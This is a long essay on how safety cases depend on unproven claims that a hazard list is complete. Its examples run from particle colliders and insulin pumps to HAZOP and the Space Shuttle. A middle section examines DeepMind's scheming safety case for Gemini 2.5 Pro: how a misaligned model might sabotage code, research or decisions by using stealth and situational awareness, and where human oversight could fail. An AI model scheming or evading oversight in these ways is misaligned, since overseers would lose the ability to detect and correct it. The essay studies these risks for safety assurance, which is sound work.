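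An argument can be unsound because it omits a hazard. Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, of the model built from the theory, and of calculation. An omission like the one at Castle Bravo is a failure of the model. As one clue to how often arguments fail, they cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and transcription. Nobody knows how well these rates carry over to safety cases, but a 1 in 10,000 chance that an argument is flawed looks optimistically low.

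Their main test case is particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, critics feared it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. A key paper in its safety report based its argument on the collisions that cosmic rays have caused for billions of years, and put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the stated risk.

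The collider's safety argument had a gap. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this and repaired the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

When the Large Hadron Collider raised fears about black holes, its physicists answered with layered arguments. They argued that any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced any dangerous ones. If they could shed their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this design because each layer covers for a failure in the one before.

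Ord and colleagues still did not think the safety report was enough. The destruction of the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the second term of the formula had to be below 1.5 in 10 million. With a flaw chance of 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%, and the report contained no argument for a figure that low. They stress that these numbers are only illustrations. They concluded that the report should not settle the question, but did not claim that the collider was dangerous. The collider has since run for years without harming the planet, but anyone would expect that at probabilities this small.

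One of the physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, went much further in a talk at Oxford and spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). That figure may fairly summarize what the theory implies. But to accept it as an estimate of the actual risk, we would have to be more certain that the theory, the model and every calculation were right than any human work has ever justified.

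One objection is that a flawed argument does not make disaster likely, since someone can give a bad reason for a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom's repair is an example, because the risk they arrived at was below one in a trillion per year, smaller than the figure in the original paper. P(X|not A) is roughly the probability a reader would give to disaster if the argument had never existed, and for particle collisions many physicists would put that far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues admit that hardly anyone knows what value to choose, so the floor the formula gives depends on judgement.

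A related objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the same objection is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny.

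The floor can matter at those larger probabilities too. Suppose an AI developer states a risk of 1 in 1,000, but its argument has a one in ten chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is 5% if the flaw exists. The total risk is then about 0.6%, six times the stated figure. These numbers are invented, but one in ten does not seem harsh for a kind of argument that developers have only recently begun to write.

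The formula applies to bounded claims as well as completeness claims, since both rest on arguments that might be flawed. But P(not A) will usually be larger for a completeness claim, because a claim to have found everything can fail in more ways.

### What survives

A developer who tries ten easy prompts and reports exactly that has made a very credible claim, but a hospital considering the model must still judge for itself how the model will behave outside those ten prompts. It would therefore be a mistake to prefer whichever claim is more probable. A completeness claim is attractive because it would settle the hospital's question, but it is only as credible as the evidence that nothing was left out.

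Even after these objections, adding "nothing relevant is missing" to a claim about a system, without changing the tests behind it, makes the claim less trustworthy. How much less depends on the evidence for the addition. More testing of the listed items provides very little. Useful evidence comes from a rule that determines what belongs on the list, or from a search by people who did not write the list and would not mind finding a gap. In a few cases, such as a check of every possible input, the difference in trust can be almost zero. Where the developer has no such evidence, a reader should treat "and there are no others" as the author's opinion.

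A reader should therefore not take a stated risk of one in a billion at face value, however carefully someone has bounded the claim, until they also give reasons to think that their argument is almost certainly sound or that little would go wrong if it were not. The longer claim may still be true, and the system may still be safe.

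## The step in a safety case that assumes the list is complete

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that an insulin pump is safe enough for routine use. Its engineers list five hazards to the patient: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and an allergic reaction to the pump's materials. They produce good evidence that each is under control. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, uses an imaginary pump with these five hazards as its main example.

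Even if all five claims are true, the pump could still be dangerous, for example because its battery can overheat and burn the patient. To conclude that the pump is safe, the engineers need one more premise, that no other hazard matters.

### The extra premise

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call a premise of this kind a side-claim. Under Assurance 2.0, their method for writing and checking safety cases, an author who divides a safety claim by hazard must include a side-claim that the analysts have identified every hazard and considered them all, singly and in combination. Combinations matter for the pump because an infection tends to raise blood sugar. Engineers who study infection and high blood sugar separately may underestimate the danger to a patient who has both.

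Write W for the side-claim, and H1 to H5 for the claims that the five hazards are under control. The step is then:

If W and H1 and H2 and H3 and H4 and H5, then the pump is safe.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that W is logically no different from the other premises. If W is false, the argument fails just as it would if the pump gave people electric shocks. But authors can easily treat W as a formality. In one simplified diagram, Hawkins and colleagues show it as an assumption: "All hazards are completely and correctly identified". Assurance 2.0 also lets an author leave a side-claim as an assumption if the author labels it as one. The illustrative argument by Feakins and colleagues concludes that there will be no catastrophe because two events are controlled, so it needs its own W.

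Some divisions need much less support. Hawkins and colleagues divide certain overdoses of insulin into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. Every such overdose must be one or the other, so the division needs no evidence, although the author still has to define "commanded" properly. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, so the definition should specify whether an infusion triggered by an attacker counts. The same argument lists the pump's three insulin delivery modes, which an engineer can check against its design. Neither logic nor a design document can supply a full list of hazards.

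### Evidence about the process

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that an author might support W with evidence that the analysts diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Evidence about how the analysts worked is only indirect evidence that the list is complete.

In their own rules for evidence, they ask authors to separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and to justify the move between them. For example, "We carried out a requirements review" is a measured claim, and "The requirements correctly describe the desired behaviour" is a useful one. For a hazard list, the measured claim might be that a qualified team completed a HAZOP, and the useful claim is that no hazard is missing. To justify moving from the first to the second, the author would have to know how often diligent teams miss hazards, which a few researchers have tried to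 measure.

Bloomfield and Rushby retell a wartime story that shows the danger of assuming that the evidence is complete. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes, and had counted the bullet holes in those that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engines had 1.11, so the fuselage seemed to need the armour more. The statistician Abraham Wald noticed that planes with heavy engine damage were missing from the count because they had crashed. A hazard list compiled from problems that people noticed and reported could similarly mislead its readers.

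Bloomfield and Rushby also describe ways to measure how much a piece of evidence is worth. One of them, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for code-breaking, compares how likely the evidence E would be if a claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Suppose that 95% of complete hazard lists come from diligent teams, but so do 80% of incomplete ones. Evidence of diligence is then worth log₁₀(0.95/0.80), or about 0.07. A value near zero means that the evidence hardly helps to tell a complete list from an incomplete one. Now suppose that a second team searches without seeing the list and finds nothing new. That is certain to happen if the list is complete, and suppose it happens 40% of the time if the list is incomplete. This result is worth log₁₀(1/0.4), or about 0.40. The numbers are invented, but the second search is generally better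 evidence because its result depends partly on whether there is anything left to find, while a team that has missed a hazard can describe its method just as truthfully as a team that has missed nothing.

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, give an extreme example of process evidence that proves nothing. They looked at a checklist for deciding how far to trust a hazard log, which is a project's record of its hazards. It has four questions:

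- If the project requires independence, did someone other than the log's developer verify it?
- Can the reader identify the manager to whom the team reports?
- Do records show who attended the hazard workshops?
- Is there information on the competence of the staff?

Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers with a long history of hopeless incompetence who work independently and attend the workshops. Their log passes every question on the checklist, because the fourth question asks only for information on competence, and a record of incompetence meets that requirement. The question was presumably meant to require evidence that the staff were good at their jobs, and rewording it to say so would exclude these two. But good engineers miss hazards too, and none of the questions is about the hazards in the log.

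Process evidence is more useful as a warning. If nobody on the team had worked with medical devices before, a reader would have good reason to distrust the list.

### Whether the step should be a proof

Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a safety case to be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. They argue that if the premises only strongly suggest the conclusion, either the reasoning is faulty or a premise is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. They accept that nobody can be certain of the premises, and ask instead for "indefeasible" confidence. This means the people writing the case must have considered and answered credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident no remaining doubt could change the decision.

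Most writing on safety arguments comes from a different tradition. Graydon and Holloway trace it mainly to the philosophy of informal argument, and especially to Stephen Toulmin, who studied how people reason in practice. People in courtrooms and hospitals usually argue that a conclusion is probably true, or true unless something unusual has happened. Hawkins and colleagues take a similar view of safety cases, where they say inductive steps "typically dominate".

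"A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments" recommends that people writing a safety case be open about what they don't know, rather than try to turn steps such as "all hazards have been identified" into proofs. It defines an assurance deficit as any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence, and it puts the discussion of these gaps in a separate "confidence argument". The main safety argument then stays short and covers only hazards and their control. For each step in the main argument, the confidence argument has to show that there are grounds for believing the step, that its assurance deficits have been identified, and that the remaining deficits are acceptable.

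For the insulin pump, they work through part of the confidence argument for the design document. One deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted the text. They judge this acceptable because nobody has reported such a fault and because tests of the finished pump would reveal a mistake in the document. They also say that the completeness of the hazard list needs a confidence argument, since an omission might invalidate the whole safety claim. They do not work through that argument, which would be much harder to make because engineers rarely design a test for a hazard they have not thought of.

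Hawkins and colleagues admit that a large case may contain too many steps for each to have its own confidence argument. They suggest prioritizing the steps that matter most for reducing risk. On that basis, the completeness of the hazard list should be a high priority.

The two approaches are more similar at this step than they look, because both require whoever writes the safety case to explain why they believe the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby make the step deductive by putting the uncertainty about missing hazards into W, while Hawkins and colleagues discuss it in a second document. The deductive form makes W hard to overlook, but the argument can look like a proof even when W is only an assumption.

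Eliminative argumentation is a method of arguing for safety by trying to refute the claim "the system is unsafe." The software engineers Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein adapted it from Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Bloomfield and Rushby, who include the method as an option in Assurance 2.0, report that Millet and colleagues have applied it successfully to real systems, including the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider.

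The method probably does make authors less complacent, because they have to look for problems. But refuting twelve reasons why the system might be unsafe establishes safety only if there are no other reasons, so they need W again, this time for a list of reasons.

### Whether "indefeasible" is a completeness claim

"No remaining doubt could change the decision" looks like a completeness claim because it covers all doubts of a certain kind, and nobody has a list of them. Bloomfield and Rushby say authors must be confident that no "overlooked or unresolved doubts" could change their assessment, but authors can write down only the unresolved ones.

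Bloomfield and Rushby would presumably begin their answer with residual doubts, which a safety case's authors have identified and decided to live with. Indefeasibility requires the authors to list each doubt and show that the risk of being wrong about it is below a threshold for concern. They must remove any doubt whose risk is above the threshold, or reduce that risk. Doubts below the threshold may stay, but the authors have to watch the total. For example, an automated tool may be unable to settle certain questions about a program, so people have to check them by hand. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ten of these might be acceptable, but not 100. Trivial doubts, such as warnings about programming style, can stay in larger numbers.

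This is a good answer for doubts that somebody has thought of. It also makes indefeasibility a more modest claim than having answered every doubt, because doubts that could not affect the decision do not count. But it does not help with overlooked doubts, and the completeness claim is about those.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that fallible people cannot know that their premises are true, and can only try to establish indefeasible belief in them. They also call indefeasibility a "stopping condition", the point at which authors have done enough. In this sense, the word describes the authors' confidence after a thorough search. Authors could turn it into a bounded claim by saying who looked for doubts, how and for how long, which doubts they found, and why none of these changes the decision. A reader who sees only the word "indefeasible" may well think that nothing could overturn the argument.

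Hawkins and colleagues face a milder form of the same difficulty, because their confidence argument must show that developers have identified the assurance deficits. They ask for this only "as completely as practicable", which is a standard of effort that other people can check.

### Putting a number on confidence

It would be convenient to calculate how much a doubtful side-claim weakens a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a simple rule, which is to multiply the confidence in W by the confidence in each of the other premises. Suppose a case lists eight hazards, and its authors are 99% confident that each is under control and 90% confident in W. Their confidence in the conclusion is then

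0.90 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.83

A more cautious rule adds up the doubts. Here, 10% for W plus 1% for each of the eight hazards makes 18%, which leaves 82% confidence.

Suppose the authors delete one of the eight hazards, along with its evidence. The product rises from 0.83 to 0.84, so their confidence goes up although they have considered less. Bloomfield and Rushby respond to this problem by pointing out that the premises no longer imply the conclusion without the deleted hazard, so somebody has to repair the argument and reconsider the numbers. That is correct, but it works only if somebody notices the gap, because the calculation gives a lower figure for a missing hazard only when a person has already reduced the confidence in W. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values mean little and that authors should use them to compare arguments.

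Graydon and Holloway examined twelve other published techniques for calculating confidence in a safety argument. They tried to reproduce each technique's own example, then varied it to see whether the results still made sense. They found implausible results for nine. For the other three, they had no suitable example to start from.

One of the nine, by Zhao and colleagues, uses a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probabilities. Its example includes a figure for confidence that hazard identification was complete. Graydon and Holloway changed that figure and left everything else alone:

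| Confidence that hazard identification is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (the original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

By this calculation, someone who is almost certain that the list is incomplete should still be 86% confident that the system is safe. The system might be safe, because the missing hazards might be minor, but an argument that relies on a list the reader doesn't trust is a poor reason to think it is.

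Under a technique by Ayoub and colleagues, a safety claim's score depends on how finely analysts divide the hazards. Graydon and Holloway made up a case with 21 hazards and very poor evidence for one of them. The safety claim scored 0.765 for sufficiency, which counted as acceptable. When they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.079. A developer could therefore raise a weak case's score by splitting its best-controlled hazards into smaller pieces.

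Graydon and Holloway object that nobody has shown that these techniques give trustworthy answers in practice. They do not say that the underlying probability theory is wrong. Only two of the twelve techniques came with any empirical assessment, one an experiment with 31 students and the other a survey of 21 safety experts. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques fail because they use one calculation to decide both whether an argument is sound and how strongly to believe it. In their own method, Assurance 2.0, people judge soundness first and calculate confidence afterwards. That seems sensible, although they had not yet tried it on Graydon and Holloway's examples when they wrote.

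### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published their scheming safety case in May 2025. They did not divide it by hazard, but it still depends on a completeness claim. The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances and the ability to use it.
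2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm has two premises. The first is that a misaligned model would need at least one of two abilities to cause severe harm, and the second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro has neither. The evidence for the second is a set of tests. The first covers every route by which a misaligned model could cause severe harm, and nobody has a list of those routes. If even one route needs neither ability, the first premise is false, whatever the test results.

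*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Then they built their own model of the system, brainstormed routes to severe harm, checked the cited evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", arguments that the case does not justify its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' natural bias in favour of their own case.

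Bloomfield was one of the six, and the team used Assurance 2.0. They also judged the case by the standard for a real decision to deploy a model, so some of their criticisms would be too harsh if DeepMind meant the case only as research.

The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded the top claim of its safety case more broadly than its argument about scheming, on the assumption that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the safety case depends mostly on oversight, which it describes only in general terms. The wording of the claim is also inconsistent. The abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram of the argument states that it "could not" cause it. The diagram refers only to "model X" in "deployment Y", without naming a particular model or setting.

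The reviewers found no precise definition of "severe harm", "internal deployment", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness". The last two are the thresholds that Gemini is supposed to fall below, so without definitions it is hard to say what the tests would have to show.

DeepMind described three ways a scheming model might do damage: sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers thought this was a useful start but found no argument that the list was complete. More generally, they found that the case lacked side-claims to justify its steps, such as claims that nothing is missing and that the parts do not interact. They also found evidence attached directly to claims, with no argument for how it supported them. Feakins and colleagues had criticised another proposed AI safety case for the same thing.

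DeepMind's wider safety framework does not fill the gap. It covers misuse, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, but not combinations of the three. It also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and from the interaction of many AI systems, both of which DeepMind has written about elsewhere.

The reviewers' list included routes to harm that do not involve scheming. Staff might rely on a model so heavily that they no longer understand the systems they are responsible for, even if the model is well behaved. Or an employee might give a model far more access than its task requires. The reviewers worked out three scenarios that begin with an employee's mistake, and judged that stealth and situational awareness would help the model in each but were not necessary. If they are right, severe harm could occur even if DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate.

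The reviewers called all three scenarios moderately plausible, based on their own judgement rather than a measured rate. Three months later, Anthropic disclosed incidents that began with a misconfiguration. These fell well short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, but they show that people make this kind of mistake.

DeepMind argued by comparison with employees that a model would have to be unusually stealthy to cause severe harm. Its diagram includes the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", which it applies to models under similar oversight. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph claiming that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. They cite the CrowdStrike outage and the faulty code deployment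 at Knight Capital as counter-examples.

The sentence in the diagram is false as written, because people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm in the CrowdStrike outage. DeepMind probably meant only deliberate harm, and the outage is weaker evidence against that version. It was an accident, and an organisation might be better at stopping sabotage than mistakes. But the top claim covers harm of any kind, so if DeepMind adopts the narrower meaning, it must narrow the top claim too.

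DeepMind also gave little support for requiring situational awareness. It called the requirement expert consensus and cited two works, but the reviewers note that one of these works also discusses alignment failures that do not need situational awareness.

The reviewers object that the second premise, that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, is too weak, since a model with only one might still do harm. Strictly speaking, this is an objection to the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities. If that were true, showing that the model lacked one would be enough. The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both, which would make the case depend less on a premise that nobody has established.

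Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one pattern, so the reviewers count them as roughly three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini does not reliably show these abilities on the tasks DeepMind designed, and weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use.

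**Unresolved defeaters.** The reviewers list twenty defeaters and mark ten as doubts that DeepMind had already raised. For example, DeepMind had noted that AI agents act faster than people, that commercial pressure might lead a developer to oversee them less strictly than employees, and that its comparisons with human performance were few and noisy. It said these doubts were important but the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risk, but they found no estimate of its size or explanation of why it was acceptable.

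An outside team doubled the published list of doubts from ten to twenty in four person-months. The comparison is rough, because several of the twenty overlap and a team looking for faults will count generously. Still, ten additional defeaters are a good reason not to treat an author's list of residual doubts as complete. The reviewers' list was also incomplete, because when they reread their first notes at the end, they found some significant points they had not followed up. One was that the case addresses whether the model could scheme, but not how likely it is to try.

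The reviewers also praised DeepMind for avoiding the harder problem of proving that its model is aligned, setting out its argument clearly and designing thoughtful tests. They call the decision to make those tests public commendable, and they say that the gaps reflect the state of the field and are not peculiar to DeepMind. The reviewers could identify twenty defeaters only because DeepMind had published its reasoning.

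Phuong clarified the top claim for the reviewers before they began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The published review includes no response from DeepMind.

The reviewers recommend limiting the top claim to severe harm through scheming in a specified setting. This would remove several defeaters, including the employee who grants too much access by mistake. The first premise would then have to cover only the routes that involve scheming. Nobody has listed those either, so DeepMind would still need a side-claim and some evidence for it.

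The narrower wording would also help anyone building on the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* uses the case as part of the safety case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. A real company doing the same would have to check whether DeepMind's assumptions about oversight held at its own company, and would need a separate argument for every kind of harm that does not involve scheming.

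## How much hazard analysis misses and how to allow for it

A developer that claims its list of risks is complete needs some idea of how much a diligent team usually misses. The earlier figures comparing one team's diligence with a second team's search were invented, but engineers in a few industries have tried to measure what analysts miss by comparing two teams' lists or by comparing predictions with what later happened.

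### Comparing two lists

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, tag them and put them back, then catch a second batch and count the tags. If half the fish in the second batch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake.

For hazards, the first team's list takes the place of the tagged fish. Suppose the first team finds N1 hazards, the second finds N2, and N12 appear on both lists. The first team has then found N12/N2 of the second team's hazards. If it did equally well on hazards in general, N1 is that same fraction of the total, so

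estimated total = N1 × N2 / N12

If one team lists 20 hazards and another lists 30, with 15 on both lists, the estimated total is 40. The teams have found 35 different hazards between them, which suggests that both missed five.

In *Measuring Hazard Identification*, Caseley, Guerra and Froome applied this formula to two contractors competing to supply the British Ministry of Defence with equipment for a land vehicle. The contractors worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to finding hazards. An independent safety auditor compared their hazard logs halfway through the assessment phase. A second auditor, who had not seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

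| Stage | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | On either list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, with optional features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without them | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

The first row's figures imply that each contractor had found only about half of the estimated total, and that about 20 hazards were on neither list. By the end, each had found more than 85%, and the formula gave an estimate of less than one hazard missing from both lists.

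The first row makes the improvement look larger than it was, because it includes optional features that the customer later abandoned. The fairer comparison is between 67.5 and 46.9. Even that fall is odd, since the two lists together shrank from 56 hazards to 46. The contractors may have merged or deleted entries, or the second auditor may have been more willing to treat two entries as the same hazard. Caseley and colleagues suggest that the contractors had become better at identifying hazards, which is plausible, but the change of auditor could also explain some of the fall.

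Matching hazards across the two lists takes judgement. One contractor wrote "Exposure to excessive noise" and the other "High audible noise level". These are probably the same hazard, although the second could also cover noise that reveals a unit's position to an enemy. One contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals, while the other wrote only "Human error". An auditor could count that as one shared hazard, three or none. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7, with almost four hazards missing from both lists.

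When only one contractor lists a hazard, the other has not necessarily missed it, because the hazard may not exist in its design. Counting such a hazard as an omission makes the estimate too high. But one contractor listed excessive vibration and left out inadequate ventilation, while the other did the opposite. The Ministry told the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions, which was useful whatever the true total.

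### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are about equally easy to find. In practice, almost any team will think of electric shock, but all of them may miss an unusual interaction between two subsystems.

Suppose a system has 80 hazards, 40 easy and 40 hard. Each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, so each lists 36 + 4 = 40 hazards. On average they will share 0.9 × 0.9 × 40 = 32.4 easy hazards and 0.1 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.4 hard ones, or 32.8 in all. The estimated total is then

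40 × 40 / 32.8 ≈ 49

The teams would conclude that they had both missed about two hazards, when the real number was about 33. These invented lists are much like the contractors' final lists, which had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common. The contractors' estimate of 46.9 hazards could therefore come from a pair of lists that is nearly complete or from a pair that lacks dozens of hard-to-find hazards.

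Similar teams make this worse, because people who search in the same way tend to overlook the same things, and a hazard that neither team could have found has no effect on the estimate. Both teams used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects. They also had common requirements, a common standard and similar staff, which Caseley and colleagues say added to their confidence in the results. Those similarities do make the comparison between the contractors fairer, but they also make it more likely that both teams missed the same hazards.

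The formula can also fail when one list contains all of the other. If one team finds 30 hazards and the other finds only 20, all of them among the 30, the estimate is 30 × 20 / 20 = 30, as if the first team had found everything. Caseley and colleagues point out that the second team may have done only a cursory search and found the easy hazards.

The outside review of DeepMind's scheming case shows how this could mislead an AI developer. The reviewers had read DeepMind's case before writing their list of doubts, so the two lists were not independent. All ten of DeepMind's doubts were among the reviewers' twenty, so the formula gives a total of 10 × 20 / 10 = 20. That would mean the reviewers had missed none, but their list turned out to be incomplete.

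An AI developer could still benefit from the method by asking two teams, working separately, to list the ways a model might cause severe harm, then publishing the size of each list and of the overlap. A small overlap would be strong evidence that each list was incomplete, but a large one would be weaker evidence of completeness, especially if both teams had read the same papers or asked the same language model for ideas.

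### How well HAZOP does

Caseley and colleagues also report experiments by a researcher named Suokas, who compared several techniques for finding hazards, including HAZOP. Suokas used three measures:

- Reliability is the share of all the hazards found in an experiment that one person or team found.
- Coverage is the share found by the method, counting only hazards of the kinds that it is meant to look for.
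- Validity is the share of the hazards in accident reports that the method had identified.

HAZOP reached 100% reliability for hazards in only one of three studies. Reliability fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the events that could lead to an accident and the constant conditions that made one more likely. Coverage was 89%. Validity was 71%, which means HAZOP missed 29% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

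Validity is the most informative of the three measures because it uses accident reports, which don't depend on what the analysts found. Reliability divides by the number of hazards the participants found between them, so a hazard that everybody missed does not lower the score. But accident reports are incomplete too, since a system may reach the end of its life before all of its hazards have caused accidents. Caseley and colleagues knew of no published case of anyone in industry using Suokas's measures, so it is hard to say how typical the numbers are.

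Experience helped less than one might expect. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards, and in another, the analysts missed over 40% of the hazards in one subsystem.

Companies also mean different things by HAZOP. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore platform operators in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*. A large majority had altered the chemical industry's guidelines in their own way. The companies varied in how they treated start-up, shutdown and maintenance, which are often more dangerous than normal running. Some kept a record for every guide word, while others recorded only the items that required action. An outsider reading the shorter record cannot tell whether the team judged an unlisted hazard to be already under control or never thought of it. Rushton and colleagues concluded that incomplete records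 substantially undermined attempts to check a study's quality.

### What NASA thought about the Space Shuttle

Analysts can list a hazard and still greatly underestimate the damage it could do. The two defence contractors agreed on the severity of only 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor expected negligible harm and the other a catastrophe. The differences often had a good explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials, but a reader who saw only one log would not have known that the rating was open to question.

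The American Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981, is a more serious example. Challenger broke up during launch in 1986 and Columbia during its return in 2003, killing both crews. *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, appeared in a report on the first accident. It noted that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, gives two formal estimates. In 1982 the J. H. Wiggins Company used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later R. K. Weatherwax relied more on data and estimated about 1 in 35.

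Near the end of the Shuttle programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which included the lessons of 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. It estimated the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12.

In February 2011, before the full study was out, the newspaper Florida Today reported odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, according to *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011). The better figure for the first flight is 1 in 12, from the paper that Hamlin presented that September. Orr (2015) confirms it with a page reference, and Benjamin and colleagues reproduce the paper's main accident scenarios, with a total probability of 8.3%, or 1 in 12.

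The retrospective estimate of 1 in 10 is still the output of a model, and the model's makers knew about both accidents. NASA lost one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 27%, so the estimate is compatible with the record. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of losing any in 25 flights would have been about 2.5%, and at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been 0.025%.

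Missing hazards explain only part of the error. Benjamin and colleagues removed from the retrospective model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to see what a detailed analysis could have found at the time. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what such an analysis would have predicted. Weatherwax was off by a factor of three, but the Wiggins estimates were too low by a factor of at least 80, so most of the Wiggins error came from not doing a detailed analysis.

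Engineers also knew about the hazards behind the accidents. Before Challenger, they knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints could fail in the cold, and before Columbia, that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the underestimates largely to confidence from earlier successes and to poorly validated models, including those used to predict damage from foam. A hazard list that included O-ring failure and foam strikes would have been complete in these respects, and NASA could still have lost both crews.

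Weatherwax's estimate and the engineers' 1 in 100 were far closer to the Shuttle's real risk than the managers' figure, and people at NASA could have taken them more seriously. The Shuttle's programme manager told Florida Today that there had been "no way to know at the time" what the real risk was, but that is true only of the exact figure.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk hardly improved during the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps after the two accidents, but it also rose at times. Benjamin and colleagues describe it rising by about 80% after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, which unexpectedly led to many more debris strikes. A completeness claim about the Shuttle could therefore have been true when it was made and become false within a year.

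### New rockets and reactors

Other new launch vehicles have a similar history. Across the vehicles Benjamin and colleagues studied, 21 of 75 early launches (28%) failed, compared with 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that conventional risk analyses usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and flight experience have removed many of the early causes of failure. Such analyses therefore understate the risk to people on the first flight.

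Nuclear power gives a weaker comparison. The American reactor study criticised for its list of scenarios predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, reactors around the world had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one in 5,000 years. Benjamin and colleagues count Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as cases of unknown or underrated risk. But the prediction was for American reactors, and only Three Mile Island was in the United States. Three accidents are also too few to determine the rate. If the prediction had been right for all reactors, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in that time.

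From this history, Benjamin and colleagues suggest how much to add to a calculated risk before a new system first operates. The addition is a multiple of the known risk:

| Kind of system | Unknown and underrated risk, as a multiple of known risk |
|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk that has levelled off | 0 |
| New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | about 1 |
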